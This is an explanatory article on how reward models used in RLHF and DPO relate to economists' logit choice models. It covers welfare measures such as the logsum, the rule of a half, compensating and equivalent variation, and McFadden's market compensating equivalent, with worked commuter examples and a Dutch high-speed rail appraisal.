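# What estimated utilities and learned rewards can say about human welfare

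## How is a reward model like an economist's model of choice?

Discrete choice analysis is the part of economics that infers what people value from their choices, such as whether to take the bus or the train, which car to buy, or whether to take a job. Economists use the estimates to forecast behaviour and to work out how much better or worse off a new railway or tax would leave people. Reward models are neural networks that AI developers fit to people's judgements about which of two answers from a language model is better. The developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Both methods use almost the same equation, so if economists can draw conclusions about human welfare from estimated utilities, it might be possible to do the same with learned rewards. That depends on what the numbers mean and what the data behind them contain.

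### A commuter's choice

Take a commuter who can get to work by bus or by train. The bus takes 40 minutes and costs $2; the train takes 25 minutes and costs $4. An analyst who has data on many such trips might summarise the predictable part of each option's appeal as a weighted sum, with weights like these (invented for the example):

V = −0.08 × minutes − 0.3 × dollars

The bus has a calculated utility of −3.8 and the train −3.2, but commuters in this position don't always take the train, because they have reasons the analyst can't see. One has a bad knee, and the station has stairs. Another likes reading on the bus. A random utility model accounts for such reasons by adding a noise term, ε, to each option's calculated utility, V. It assumes that the person picks the option with the highest total, U = V + ε.

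How many people take the train then depends on the distribution of the noise. The usual assumption is that each option gets its own independent draw from a Gumbel distribution (also known as the extreme-value distribution), which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Convenience has a lot to do with this. *Analysis of Discrete Choice Models* (2015) puts the popularity of the resulting model down to its simple closed-form formulas. The result is the logit model, in which the probability of choosing option i is

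P(i) = exp(V_i) / Σ_j exp(V_j)

where the sum runs over all the options. For the commuter this gives the train a probability of 65 percent. That could mean that 65 of every 100 such commuters take the train, or that one commuter takes it on 65 mornings out of 100.

Adding a bicycle to the menu reduces the shares of both the train and the bus, but the ratio between them stays at about 1.8 to 1. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It is often unrealistic, but it lets an analyst study any two options from a larger menu without considering the rest.

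### From two options to a reward model

With only two options, A and B, the formula shrinks to

P(A over B) = exp(V_A) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_A − V_B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains it through games between players: each player has a fixed ability, each game's outcome is partly luck, and a statistician can estimate the abilities from the record of wins and losses. Only the gap between the two scores affects the prediction. Different assumptions about the noise give different formulas, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes that normally distributed noise leads to the Thurstone–Mosteller model.

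To get to a reward model, replace the commuter's situation with a prompt and the means of transport with answers. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, draw exactly this parallel. Training then goes roughly as follows, in the standard version that Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one.
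2. The developer takes a language model and adds a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of an answer into a single number, the reward.
3. The network scores both answers, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the gap between the scores into a probability that the person would choose as they did.
4. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make that probability higher, and moves on to more comparisons.

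Suppose the network scores the preferred answer 0.6 above the other. The formula then gives the person's actual choice a probability of 65 percent. The network is trained to reduce a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which here is 0.44. If the network had scored the rejected answer 0.6 higher instead, the probability would be 35 percent and the penalty 1.04. An economist fitting a logit model to commuters' choices minimises the same penalty, but the economist's V is typically a short sum of named attributes such as minutes and dollars, while the developer's is whatever a large network can compute from a text.

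The reward model then goes to work in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The developer starts with a language model that can already follow instructions, has it produce answers, scores them with the reward model, and changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. There is a brake on this. The quantity to maximise is the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

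average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

where β sets how strong the brake is. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the brake: the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the language model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

RLHF is now only one part of this stage of training. Lambert describes it alongside instruction tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Human comparisons are still used largely for style and for preferences that are hard to write down, where there is no correct answer to check against.

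### Where the formula came from

Psychologists used models of noisy utility before economists did. *Analysis of Discrete Choice Models* credits the random utility model to Thurstone in 1927, and early models of this family described how people tell one perceptual stimulus from another. The economist Daniel McFadden began working on the problem in 1965, when a graduate student at Berkeley asked for help with data on where California's highway department had chosen to put freeways, according to Econlib's *Daniel L. McFadden*. He had a solution by 1968. In Access Magazine, he writes that he turned the ideas of Thurstone, Marschak and Luce into a practical method. The work changed economists' subject matter as well as their technique. Before the 1960s, economists who took their theory to data used figures for whole markets and treated the market as one representative person, McFadden (2000) recalls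 in *Economic Choices*.

In 1987, John Rust extended the logit model to choices whose consequences unfold over time. A maintenance manager deciding whether to replace a bus engine now or run it another month has to weigh the replacement cost against later breakdowns. Rust's choice probabilities keep their logit form, but V becomes the immediate reward plus the expected value of everything that follows.

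Computer scientists later developed a similar method for inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of working out from an agent's behaviour what reward it is pursuing. Many different rewards usually fit the same behaviour. The maximum-entropy approach of Ziebart and colleagues (2008, 2010) considers all the patterns of behaviour that match the observed averages and chooses the most random one, on the grounds that it assumes the least. The solution is a logit formula. In an early test on taxi routes in Pittsburgh, the method correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the paths in data held back from the fitting. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that this method and Rust's are almost equivalent, though they were developed independently.

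Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the latest link. They begin from a known fact about the RLHF objective: the language model that maximises it gives each answer a probability proportional to

(probability under the starting model) × exp(reward / β)

which is a logit formula with a head start for answers the starting model already favoured. Read backwards, this expresses the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities:

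reward = β × log(new probability / old probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. A developer can therefore put the rest into the Bradley–Terry formula and fit the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, traces a single line of descent from McFadden through Rust and maximum entropy to DPO. That seems right as a history of the mathematics, but less accurate as a history of who read whom. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* traces the formula in the founding RLHF paper of 2017 to a choice rule from Luce and Shepard, which comes mostly from psychology, and Lambert remarks that the RLHF literature rarely mentions inverse reinforcement learning.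 RLHF researchers adopted the formula, but it isn't clear that they also adopted the economists' reasons for connecting it to welfare.

### Three things the number could mean

The most modest way to read an estimated utility is as a predictor of choices. For his best-known test, McFadden forecast what share of people would use the Bay Area Rapid Transit system around San Francisco, which was still under construction. Econlib reports that the official forecast was 15 percent and that McFadden's model gave 6.3 percent. Passenger counts can show which forecast was closer without any theory of wellbeing. In a speech on the Nobel Foundation's page *Daniel L. McFadden*, he described himself and his fellow laureate James Heckman as engineers of "machines that explain how people make choices".

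A reward function that predicts people's choices well may not be the reward they were pursuing. Rawat and Rust give an example for choices over time, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that people choose it. This reward reproduces the observed behaviour perfectly, but it generally isn't the one people were pursuing, because it combines what an action yields now with what it leads to later. Its predictions can also fail if the environment changes.

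We can also read the number more ambitiously, as a measure of how strongly someone prefers one thing to another. Economists distinguish ordinal from cardinal utility. An ordinal utility only ranks options, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C mean the same as scores of 300, 2 and 1. With a cardinal utility, the sizes of the gaps are also meaningful, so we can say whether the step from B to A is bigger than the step from C to B.

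The gap between two options' logit scores is a poor guide to how strongly people prefer one to the other, even though the scores look cardinal. The gap is calculated from how often people choose each option, together with an assumption about the noise. An option that wins 65 percent of the time is ahead by about 0.6, and one that wins 90 percent of the time is ahead by 2.2. If two answers are identical except that one contains a typo, nearly everyone will prefer the clean one, say 99 percent, which gives a gap of 4.6. If one of two pieces of medical advice is dangerous but the danger is hard to spot, perhaps only 65 percent of people will choose the safe one, which gives a gap of 0.6. If these gaps measured importance, the typo would matter more than seven times as much as the danger.

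There are other routes to cardinal utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's choices among gambles obey certain axioms, those choices determine the relative spacing between the utilities of the outcomes. If someone is indifferent between getting B for sure and a coin toss between A and C, B's utility is exactly halfway between those of A and C. The standard comparison of two finished answers involves no gamble, and Lambert doubts that the axioms describe the people doing the comparing, whose preferences shift over time and with how a screen displays the options. Developers could also ask people how much better one answer is than the other. Some do, but Lambert reports that the most common practice is to discard this information and keep only which answer was preferred. For Llama 2, Meta used it to require a wider gap in scores where the stated preference was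 stronger. Meta dropped this for Llama 3 because the improvement had shrunk as training scaled up.

The most ambitious reading is that utility measures how well off someone is. This goes further than saying that it measures what they want, since a smoker can want a cigarette very much and be worse off for having it. Economists routinely read utility this way, and they state their assumptions. Rawat and Rust describe a model of the Danish car market that Gillingham and colleagues published in 2022. The model estimates drivers' preferences from their decisions about owning and trading cars under Denmark's very high tax on new ones, and then simulates other taxes. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel leaves most Danes better off, raises more revenue and cuts emissions. "Better off" here means higher on the utility scale that the model estimated from the choices.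 This result assumes that people choose what best serves their own ends, given what they believe, and it depends on further restrictions that the data cannot confirm. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that the assumption about choice is weak, because people evidently aren't perfect optimisers if a chess program can now beat every human player.

The welfare estimate depends on what the noise represents. In the models of McFadden and Rust, it is part of what the person cares about, visible to them and hidden from the analyst. The commuter with the bad knee is right to take the bus, and the economist's welfare measure (the logsum, which is the expected utility of the best option) includes that benefit in the value of having a bus. Some work on inverse reinforcement learning instead treats the noise as error, in which case some of the 35 percent who take the bus are making a mistake. Both interpretations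 give the same forecast of ridership but different estimates of how much the commuters gain from having a bus.

With reward models, it is easy to confuse predicting which text people will choose with measuring how good the text is. Lambert describes the output as the relative likelihood that people choose a text, which is a prediction, but elsewhere sums up the reward model's job as the question "How good is this whole answer?" The confusion does little harm for most engineering purposes because, as Lambert also says, developers judge RLHF by how well the resulting model performs. It matters when someone claims that a higher reward leaves people better off. Rawat argues that "preference optimization is not welfare analysis unless the learned reward has a structural interpretation", meaning that the reward must represent what people were actually trying to get, not merely reproduce their choices.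 Economists have an argument for interpreting their own estimates that way. Whether it also applies to reward models depends on how the argument works, and in particular on the role of the fare in the commuter's equation.

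## How do economists turn estimated utilities into money?

Economists use the fare to express utility, which has no natural unit, in money. Suppose a railway company speeds up the commuter's train, and a transport ministry wants to compare the benefit to passengers with the cost. A model fitted to people's choices shows how much the train's utility has risen, but the average commuter gains less than that. People who were already on the train get the full improvement, people who switch from the bus get part of it, and people who stay on the bus get none. Economists use the logsum to find the average gain, then convert it to euros by dividing it by the effect of one euro on utility.

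Suppose, using rounder numbers than before, that the bus and the train both have a calculated utility of −1, so each attracts half the commuters. Each extra euro on a fare lowers that option's utility by 0.5. If the railway then improves the train enough to raise its utility to −0.5, the logit formula puts the train's new share at 62 percent. The benefit averages about 56 cents a trip across all commuters, including those who still take the bus.

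### The utility of the best option

Since people choose the option with the highest total utility, U, the utility they end up with is the maximum of the options' totals. The analyst can't say what that maximum is for a particular person on a particular morning, but it is possible to work out the average, and Gumbel noise makes this easy. The probability that a Gumbel draw falls below some number x is

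Pr(ε < x) = exp(−e^(−x))

Option j's total utility is below x whenever its noise is below x − V_j, which has probability

Pr(U_j < x) = exp(−e^(V_j) × e^(−x))

The best option's utility is below x only if every option's utility is. The draws are independent, so the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities, and multiplying exponentials means adding their exponents:

Pr(max U < x) = exp(−[Σ_j e^(V_j)] × e^(−x))

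This is the formula for a single option again, except that a sum over all the options has replaced e^(V_j). The best option's utility therefore behaves like the utility of one option whose calculated part is

L = ln Σ_j exp(V_j)

This is the logsum. *Logit with multiple alternatives* uses the same property to derive the logit formula. It finds the probability that someone takes the train by merging all the other options into one composite option and comparing the train with that.

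The average Gumbel draw is Euler's constant, about 0.577, so the expected utility of the best option is L + 0.577. The constant is the same before and after the train improves, so it cancels when we subtract one expected utility from the other. The logsum rises by 0.281, from ln(2e^(−1)) = −0.307 to ln(e^(−0.5) + e^(−1)) = −0.026.

Only the rise in the logsum is meaningful. If an analyst added 10 to the utility of both options, before and after, the model would predict the same choices. The logsum would be 10 higher in both situations, so the rise would still be 0.281.

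At the start, the logsum is 0.693 higher than the utility of either option alone, and that gap is the value of having a choice. The bus may be better on a morning when the commuter's knee hurts, and the train when there is a book to finish. Small and Verhoef (2007), in *The Economics of Urban Transportation*, point out that without noise a traveller would care only about the best option, so improving an inferior one would be worthless. With noise, any option might be the best on a given day, and the more noise there is, the more the number of options adds to the logsum.

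This part of the logsum can be misleading because it depends on the assumption that the noise draws are independent. If the bus company paints half its buses blue, and the analyst lists red and blue buses as separate options, each with a utility of −1, the logsum rises by 0.405 even though nobody is better off. McFadden's *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* addresses this kind of problem for housing, where two homes in the same neighbourhood share many features that the analyst can't see. Its more general model has a parameter for how similar such options are. When the parameter is zero, the model reduces to the ordinary logit model. As it approaches one, two options with equal utility count as a single option, so the blue buses would add nothing to the logsum.

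### An area under a demand curve

There is another way to arrive at the 0.281, which explains why economists accept it as a measure of benefit. Suppose the train's utility rises by a tiny amount. Everyone already on the train gains that amount. Hardly anyone switches, and the few who do were almost indifferent between the two options to begin with, so switching gains them next to nothing. The average gain is therefore the tiny rise multiplied by the train's share of passengers. Calculus gives the same result, since the derivative of the logsum with respect to an option's utility is that option's choice probability:

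∂L/∂V_i = exp(V_i) / Σ_j exp(V_j) = P(i)

Suppose the train's utility rises from −1 to −0.5 in many tiny steps. Half the commuters benefit from the first step, and 62 percent benefit from the last. If the share had been 50 percent throughout, the average gain per commuter would total 0.25, and if it had been 62 percent, the total would be 0.31. The exact total is 0.281, which is the area under the curve that relates the train's share to its utility.

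This curve is a kind of demand curve. An ordinary demand curve shows how much of a good people buy at each price. In *Forecasting*, Bierlaire draws the equivalent for a choice model, replacing quantity with the probability of choosing an option and price with the negative of the option's utility. Moving up the vertical axis then makes the option worse, as a higher price would.

When several options change at once, a logit model gives the same total whichever change we count first. Suppose the bus also improves by 0.5. If we count the train's improvement first, it adds 0.281 and the bus's then adds 0.219. If we count the bus's improvement first, it adds 0.281 and the train's then adds 0.219. The total is 0.5 either way, as it should be when every option improves by 0.5. Bierlaire gives the general condition for this, which is that a small rise in the bus's utility must change the train's share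 by as much as the same rise in the train's utility changes the bus's share. The logit model satisfies it. So the logsum can value a whole package of changes, but there is no single right answer to how much of the total the train contributed.

Economists have long used areas under demand curves to measure how much buyers benefit. In 1844 Jules Dupuit worked out that if an extra unit of money always adds the same utility, the demand curve shows the extra utility of each additional unit of the good. The area between the curve and the price is then the consumer surplus, the amount buyers would have been willing to pay beyond what they did pay. Economists usually derived such measures by assuming that people respond to a price change by buying a little more or a little less. But a commuter either takes the train or doesn't, so individual demand jumps from zero to one when the fare falls low enough,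 and some economists doubted that the usual welfare measures made sense in such cases.

Rosen and Small (1979), in *Applied Welfare Economics with Discrete Choice Models*, showed that the jump itself adds nothing to a person's gain or loss, because the bus and the train are equally good for that person at the fare where they switch. We can therefore add up the effects of small price changes on either side of that fare and ignore the switch. Summing over people gives an area next to a smooth total demand curve, even though no individual's demand is smooth. Rosen and Small also extended the argument to quality improvements, such as a faster train, and derived the logsum as the special case for logit models. The paper was published in *Econometrica* in 1981 and remains a standard reference for the method.

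### From utility to euros

The last step is to divide by the marginal utility of income, which is the utility a person gets from one more euro. In the example a euro on the fare lowers utility by 0.5. A euro off the fare is a euro the commuter can spend on something else, so an extra euro must be worth 0.5. The general formula is

change in consumer surplus = (L after − L before) / marginal utility of income

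which here is 0.281 / 0.5, or about €0.56 a trip. If 10,000 people a day make this trip, the improvement is worth roughly €5,600 a day to them. Since the calculated utilities already include the fares, this is a benefit over and above what people pay.

Small and Verhoef warn that it would be "completely wrong" to look directly at how utility changes with income in a choice model. A pay rise makes the commuter better off on both the bus and the train, and anything that adds the same amount to every option's utility has no effect on choices, so this benefit can't be estimated from choice data. The model can detect only how income changes the gap between the options, for instance because richer people mind the bus more, and that effect doesn't measure how much good the money does them overall. A fare can affect choices because people pay it only if they choose the option it belongs to.

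The 56 cents is an average over all commuters. An improvement of 0.5 has the same effect on choices as taking €1 off the train fare. The 50 percent of commuters who would have taken the train anyway gain the full euro, while the 38 percent who stay on the bus gain nothing. The remaining 12 percent switch to the train and gain 50.5 cents on average. Their gains range from almost nothing, for those who only just prefer the improved train, to almost a euro, for those who had nearly taken it before.

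### The rule of a half

Transport planners usually take a shortcut, which is to assume that switchers gain exactly half. This gives the rule of a half:

benefit = ½ × (trips before + trips after) × reduction in cost per trip

"Cost" here normally includes the fare plus travel time converted into money. In the example, the rule gives ½ × (0.50 + 0.62) × €1 = €0.56, which matches the logsum to the cent.

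The rule of a half treats the demand curve as a straight line between two points. Almost any curve is close to straight over a small change, but the error grows as the change gets larger. If the train's improvement were eight times as big, equivalent to €8 off the fare, the logsum would give a benefit of €6.65 a trip and the rule of a half €5.93. The rule also needs a cost before and a cost after, so it can't value a new option, such as a first tram line. The logsum can, because a new option adds a term to the sum, but the warning about blue buses is especially relevant in that case.

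Despite this, governments mostly use the rule of a half. Nellthorp, Batley and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare Appraisal under Land Use Change*, a report for the UK Department for Transport, describe it as the practice in the UK and many other countries. For very large projects, such as high-speed rail lines, British practice is to split the change into smaller steps and apply the rule to each. They object less to the rule's handling of curvature than to its counting only changes in the cost of travel. Travellers can also benefit when a destination becomes more attractive, say because new shops or employers have moved in, even if the cost of getting there stays the same. They propose a formula that adds the attractiveness of destinations to the utilities inside a logsum, along with a version of the rule of a half that approximates it.

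### What has to be true

The calculation divides by a single number, so a euro has to be worth the same before and after the change. More generally, there must be no income effects, meaning that becoming a little richer or poorer wouldn't change people's choices between bus and train. This is rarely exactly right, but it can be close enough. Small and Verhoef consider a 50 percent rise in the price of petrol for people who spend 2 percent of their budget on it. The rise leaves them about 1 percent poorer, and the effect of that loss on their spending is minor next to the direct effect of the higher price. Without income effects, the change in consumer surplus also equals the compensating variation, the sum of money that would leave the person exactly as well off as before the change.

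The method also assumes that the policy changes only the calculated part of utility and not the distribution of the noise. Suppose the railway's improvement is free wifi. Commuters who work on the train gain a lot and those who sleep on it gain nothing. If the analyst can't tell the two groups apart, these differences end up in the noise. The train's noise is now more spread out, and the simple logsum no longer applies. *The logsum as an evaluation measure* (de Jong, Daly and colleagues, 2005) describes a fix that treats the population as a mixture of groups with different tastes, computes a logsum for each group and averages the results. If the groups also differ in how much they care about money, the analyst has to convert each logsum into euros before averaging.

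To value improvements in quality, Rosen and Small also have to assume that an option's quality stops mattering to people when it becomes so expensive that nobody chooses it. This is reasonable for trains that people value only as transport, but it would fail for something people value without using it, such as a railway that a town is proud of.

The logsum also treats the noise as a real part of what people get. Suppose instead that it is error, so that the bus and the train are equally good for everyone at the start and people choose between them by something like a coin toss. After the improvement, the 62 percent who take the train each gain a full euro, so the average benefit is 62 cents instead of 56. The interpretation of the noise makes little difference to the value of a modest improvement like this one, but it matters much more to the value of having a second option at all. Having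 a bus as well as an equally good train is worth 0.693 / 0.5, or €1.39 a trip, if the noise is real, and nothing if it is error.

### Who worked it out

Several people arrived at the logsum separately, mostly while trying to evaluate roads and railways. According to de Jong and colleagues, Cochrane gave the formula in 1975 and referred to work by Neuburger from 1971, although many papers credit Williams (1977), in *On the Formation of Travel Demand Models and Economic Evaluation Measures*, with first proposing it as a measure of consumer surplus. Williams cites Neuburger and a 1969 paper by Wilson and Kirwan. De Jong's co-author Andrew Daly was already using the logsum to assess transport projects before 1977.

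Neuburger's paper was hard to build on. When Nellthorp and colleagues reworked its mathematics more than fifty years later, they found many errors, though they reproduced the main results. Williams used random utility theory to forecast how people will travel and to measure how much they benefit, deriving both from the same assumptions about choice. Before that, a planner could predict behaviour with one theory and value it with another. Williams, and Daly and Zachary in 1978, also showed how to use the logsum of one decision, such as how to travel, in a model of a larger one, such as where to go. McFadden calls the logsum the "inclusive value" and credits Ben-Akiva with its correct definition. He proved that the link between expected utility and choice probabilities holds for a much wider family of models than the logit.

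### A fast train in the Netherlands

Few planners used the logsum to assess real projects before 2000, despite its theoretical advantages. De Jong and colleagues tested it on Rondje Randstad, a proposed Dutch high-speed rail link between Amsterdam, The Hague, Rotterdam and Utrecht. They ran the Dutch government's national transport model for 2020 with and without the project, then valued the difference in several ways.

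The project had a modest effect on travel. The number of train tours (journeys out and back) on an average working day rose by 1.1 percent, from about 861,000 to 871,000. Commuters' average time on the train fell by less than 40 seconds, from 62.26 to 61.62 minutes.

The conventional method multiplies these time savings by a value of time, which here came from surveys in 1997 and 1998 in which travellers chose between hypothetical trips. About 506,000 commuters a day were already on the train and got the full saving, about 5,400 hours in total. Another 7,500 switched to the train and, by the rule of a half, got half the saving each, or about 40 hours in total. Nearly all the benefit therefore went to existing passengers, so the result hardly depended on how switchers were treated, which is where the rule of a half and the logsum differ.

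These were the estimated benefits for travellers in 2020, in 2003 prices:

| Method | Million euros a year |
|---|---|
| Conventional, counting only time on the train | 24 |
| Conventional, also counting travel to and from stations | 58 |
| Logsum, converted with the survey values of time | 44 or 51 |
| Logsum, converted with the model's own cost coefficients | 56 |

The conventional estimate more than doubles once it includes the bus rides at either end. The project would shift passengers towards large stations, which have better local connections. A planner using the conventional method has to decide which parts of a journey to include. The logsum automatically includes everything that affects choices in the model, including waiting time.

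De Jong and colleagues call the similarity between 56 and 58 "just a coincidence". The two calculations count different things and use different values of time, and these differences happen to offset each other.

The differences among the logsum figures are more informative, because the figures all start from the same predicted changes in utility. In one method, the researchers converted utility into minutes, using the model's estimate of how much people dislike a minute on the train, and then converted minutes into euros with the survey values. This gave 44 million when done separately for five income groups and 51 million when done for everyone together. In the other, they converted utility directly into euros, using the model's estimate of how much people dislike paying, and got 56 million.

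The choice of route can change the result. Suppose a gain in utility equals 20 minutes saved. The gain is worth €3 if the surveys value an hour at €9, but €4 if people in the model behave as though an hour were worth €12. In the Dutch case, the surveys gave higher values of time than the model for shopping and business trips, but lower ones for well-paid commuters, who make up a large part of the train's passengers. According to the Dutch study, both routes would have led to about the same total if the model's implied values of time had been used. The study favours the direct conversion, on the grounds that it is inconsistent to predict people's behaviour with one trade-off between time and money and then value the result with another.

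The direct conversion was also difficult, because the Dutch model has no single marginal utility of income to divide by. The model uses the logarithm of the cost, so an extra euro matters much more on a cheap trip than on an expensive one, and the strength of this effect differs between income groups. The researchers therefore averaged over all the trips in each group. For trips that cost nothing, such as those on foot, the formula would have required dividing by zero, so they assumed a cost of one guilder.

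## What if the value of money changes with income?

The logsum measure works only if a euro adds the same amount to utility before and after the change. If the value of a euro changes, taking away people's consumer surplus after an improvement won't necessarily leave them as well off as they were before it. McFadden (2017) recounts in *Foundations of Welfare Economics and Product Market Applications* that John Hicks saw this difficulty in 1939. Hicks proposed two measures that avoid it by definition.

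### Paying for an improvement or going without it

Suppose the railway improves the train. The compensating variation (CV) is the sum we could take from a commuter afterwards to leave them exactly as well off as before. The equivalent variation (EV) is the sum we could give them instead of the improvement to make them just as well off as the improvement would have. In a choice model, people are as well off as their best option makes them, so for someone with income y:

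best utility (after the change, income y − CV) = best utility (before the change, income y)

best utility (after the change, income y) = best utility (before the change, income y + EV)

CV is the most the commuter would pay for the better train, and EV is the least they would accept to go without it. Both are negative if the change is for the worse. The commuter's best option may be the bus on one side of an equation and the train on the other.

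If every euro adds the same amount μ to utility, both measures equal the logsum measure. Taking CV euros from the commuter lowers the utility of every option by μ × CV. The best option is still the best, and its utility has fallen by that amount, so

best utility after − μ × CV = best utility before

CV is therefore the rise in the best option's utility, divided by μ. Giving the commuter EV euros before the change raises every option's utility by μ × EV, so EV equals CV. The rise in the best option's utility differs between commuters because of the noise, but on average it equals the rise in the logsum. *Consumers' welfare and compensating variation* (Delle Site, de Palma and Kilani, 2021) credits the general proof to *Computing willingness-to-pay in random utility models* (McFadden, 1999).

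Batley and Dekker (2019), in *The Intuition Behind Income Effects of Price Changes in Discrete Choice Models*, list the assumptions about money behind the logsum measure. A euro added to the fare must lower utility by exactly as much as a euro taken off income. The value of a euro must also be the same on the bus as on the train, and it must not depend on the fares.

Now suppose that money matters less the more of it people have. A commuter has €1,000 a month to spend, and a train pass costs €200 and a bus pass €100, which leaves €800 or €900 for everything else. Utility depends on the natural logarithm of what is left, a common choice in applied work, so an extra euro adds about 1/800 for someone with a train pass. The railway then makes an improvement that adds 0.25 to the train's utility. (That is a huge improvement, chosen to make the differences visible.)

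For a commuter who takes the train anyway, CV is the payment that lowers the logarithm by 0.25. This cuts the €800 to 800 × e^(−0.25) = €623, so CV is €177. EV is the gift that raises the logarithm by 0.25, taking the €800 to €1,027, so EV is €227. Dividing 0.25 by the starting value of a euro gives €200, which differs from both because a euro is worth more to the commuter when they have less money.

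With an improvement of 0.01, CV would be €7.96 and EV €8.04. Transport planners have traditionally ignored income effects because the changes they deal with are usually small relative to income. Delle Site and colleagues warn that ignoring these effects will become harder to defend if governments start charging travellers the full social cost of their journeys.

### Which average?

An analyst can't see the noise, so they can't work out any particular commuter's CV. In *Welfare Analysis with Discrete Choice Models* (1996, first written in 1985), Hanemann points out that economists had been summarising the unknown CVs in three ways without noticing that they were different. The first is the average CV. The second is the single payment that would return average utility to its original level. The third is the median CV, the payment that half of people would be willing to make.

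Without income effects, the average CV and the payment that restores average utility are the same, at least when a euro is worth the same to everyone. With income effects they separate. Hanemann's numerical example has three options, with a different marginal utility of income for each. One option improves by an amount worth 2 units of money to anyone who already uses it. The results depend on how popular that option was to begin with:

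| Share choosing the option, before and after | Average CV | Payment that restores average utility | Median CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6%, then 33% | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 33%, then 79% | 1.14 | 1.18 | 1.31 |
| 79%, then 96% | 1.80 | 1.81 | 2.00 |

The median is zero in the top row because two-thirds of people don't use the option even after it improves. The median would be the right figure for predicting a referendum on a flat charge. But a government comparing total benefits with total costs needs the average, because multiplying it by the number of people gives the total benefit.

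The payment that restores average utility is close to the average CV here, but it is flawed in principle because it depends on which utility function we use to represent people's choices. If we replaced every utility with its exponential, people would make the same choices and each person would have the same CV, so the average and median CV wouldn't change, but the payment that restores average utility generally would. Hanemann concludes that this measure implies a cardinal concept of utility, and choices alone don't provide one.

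### From one commuter to the average

The average CV was laborious to calculate at first. McFadden's 1999 method was to simulate it. In the example with the monthly passes, suppose that half the commuters initially prefer each option. The computer draws noise terms for an imaginary commuter, and these put the bus ahead by 0.1 before the improvement and the train ahead by 0.15 afterwards. A payment of €111 would bring the train's utility back down by 0.15, so this commuter's CV is €111. Another imaginary commuter prefers the train from the start and has a CV of €177. A third prefers the bus by 0.4 and has a CV of zero. After many thousands of draws, the average CV settles at about €94. The same method gives an average EV of about €121.

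The old formula can't reproduce either figure. The logsum rises by 0.133, which is worth €106 using a train passenger's value of a euro and €120 using a bus passenger's. Dagsvik and Karlström (2004), in *Compensated Variation and Hicksian Choice Probabilities in Random Utility Models*, state that nothing analogous to the logsum exists when utility is nonlinear in income, but they found exact formulas that make simulation unnecessary.

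The idea is easiest to see when only the train improves. A commuter would pay more than €50 for the improvement if they would take the improved train at a surcharge of €50, with the bus unchanged. The logit formula puts the share who would do so at 55 percent. The share falls to 53 percent at a surcharge of €100 and to 50 percent at €177, where the surcharge cancels out the improvement. No one would pay more than €177. The shares at every surcharge up to that amount give the whole distribution of CV, and the area under this curve from €0 to €177 is the average, €94.

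When several options change, the formula for a logit model becomes

Pr(CV > c) = Σ_(j still better) exp(H_j) / Σ_k exp(H_k)

where H_j is either option j's old utility or its new utility after a payment of c, whichever is higher. The upper sum includes only the options that are still better than before once the person has paid. An analyst then needs one numerical integration to get the average, which ordinary software can do quickly. If utility is linear in income, the integral simplifies to the logsum formula.

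These formulas assume that each person's noise stays the same when the policy changes. Dagsvik and Karlström consider this reasonable if the noise represents tastes, but less so if it also includes unmeasured features of the options, since a policy might change those. Without income effects, the average CV doesn't depend on whether the same commuters have bad knees before and after the improvement, as long as bad knees stay equally common. With income effects it can, so the analyst also has to assume something about who has bad knees afterwards.

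### When nobody pays the compensation

CV and EV both describe payments that arrive before people choose, and their definitions allow for the payment to change the choice. A commuter who has just handed over €177 might take the bus to save money. In practice the payment is often imaginary or comes years later. McFadden's 2017 paper covers future policies and also past harms, such as a company selling a defective product or fixing its price. The customers chose without compensation, as they would have if the company had behaved properly. Any payment comes afterwards, and the question is how large it must be to fully compensate them.

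McFadden proposes a measure for this purpose, the market compensating equivalent (MCE):

MCE = (best utility without the wrongdoing − best utility as things were) / marginal utility of income as things were

Both utilities come from choices people make at their actual incomes, and the conversion uses the value of a euro in the world they live in. McFadden argues that MCE is also the better measure for a future policy if the government only wants to know whether the winners could compensate the losers and doesn't intend to make them do it. MCE is also easier to calculate because it doesn't require searching for a payment that balances an equation.

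Suppose the railway had promised its improvement and failed to deliver it. The regular train passenger's MCE is 0.25 × 800 = €200. The average for all commuters is €107, between the CV of €94 and the EV of €121.

The argument about timing is persuasive, but Hicks's objection still partly applies to MCE. If the passenger gets the €200 and spends it in one month, their utility rises by 0.223, which is less than the 0.25 they lost. If they spread it over a year, the total gain is 0.247, still slightly less than the loss. McFadden presents MCE as an approximation to the ideal payment when the harm and the compensation occur in different periods, and the approximation is good as long as the payment is small relative to what the person has to spend over time.

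MCE also depends on the scale of utility. If we replace the passenger's utility with its exponential, their choices stay the same but their MCE becomes €227. McFadden acknowledges this and says that other criteria may be needed to choose between versions. CV and EV don't have this problem for an individual, because they depend only on whether one situation is as good as another.

The choice of measure matters more in some cases than in others. In one of McFadden's examples, a price-fixing agreement raises the price of a tablet computer from $90 to $110 for people with incomes of $50,000. In one version of the simulation, the average loss per person (including people who don't buy a tablet) is $9.886 by MCE and EV, and $9.883 by CV. The treatment of the noise affects who should get the money much more. If consumers' noise terms are the same at both prices, the average loss is $19.96 for people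 who bought the tablet and about $2.10 for those who didn't. If consumers get new noise terms at each price, the average losses are $18.61 and $3.34.

### Without a formula for utility

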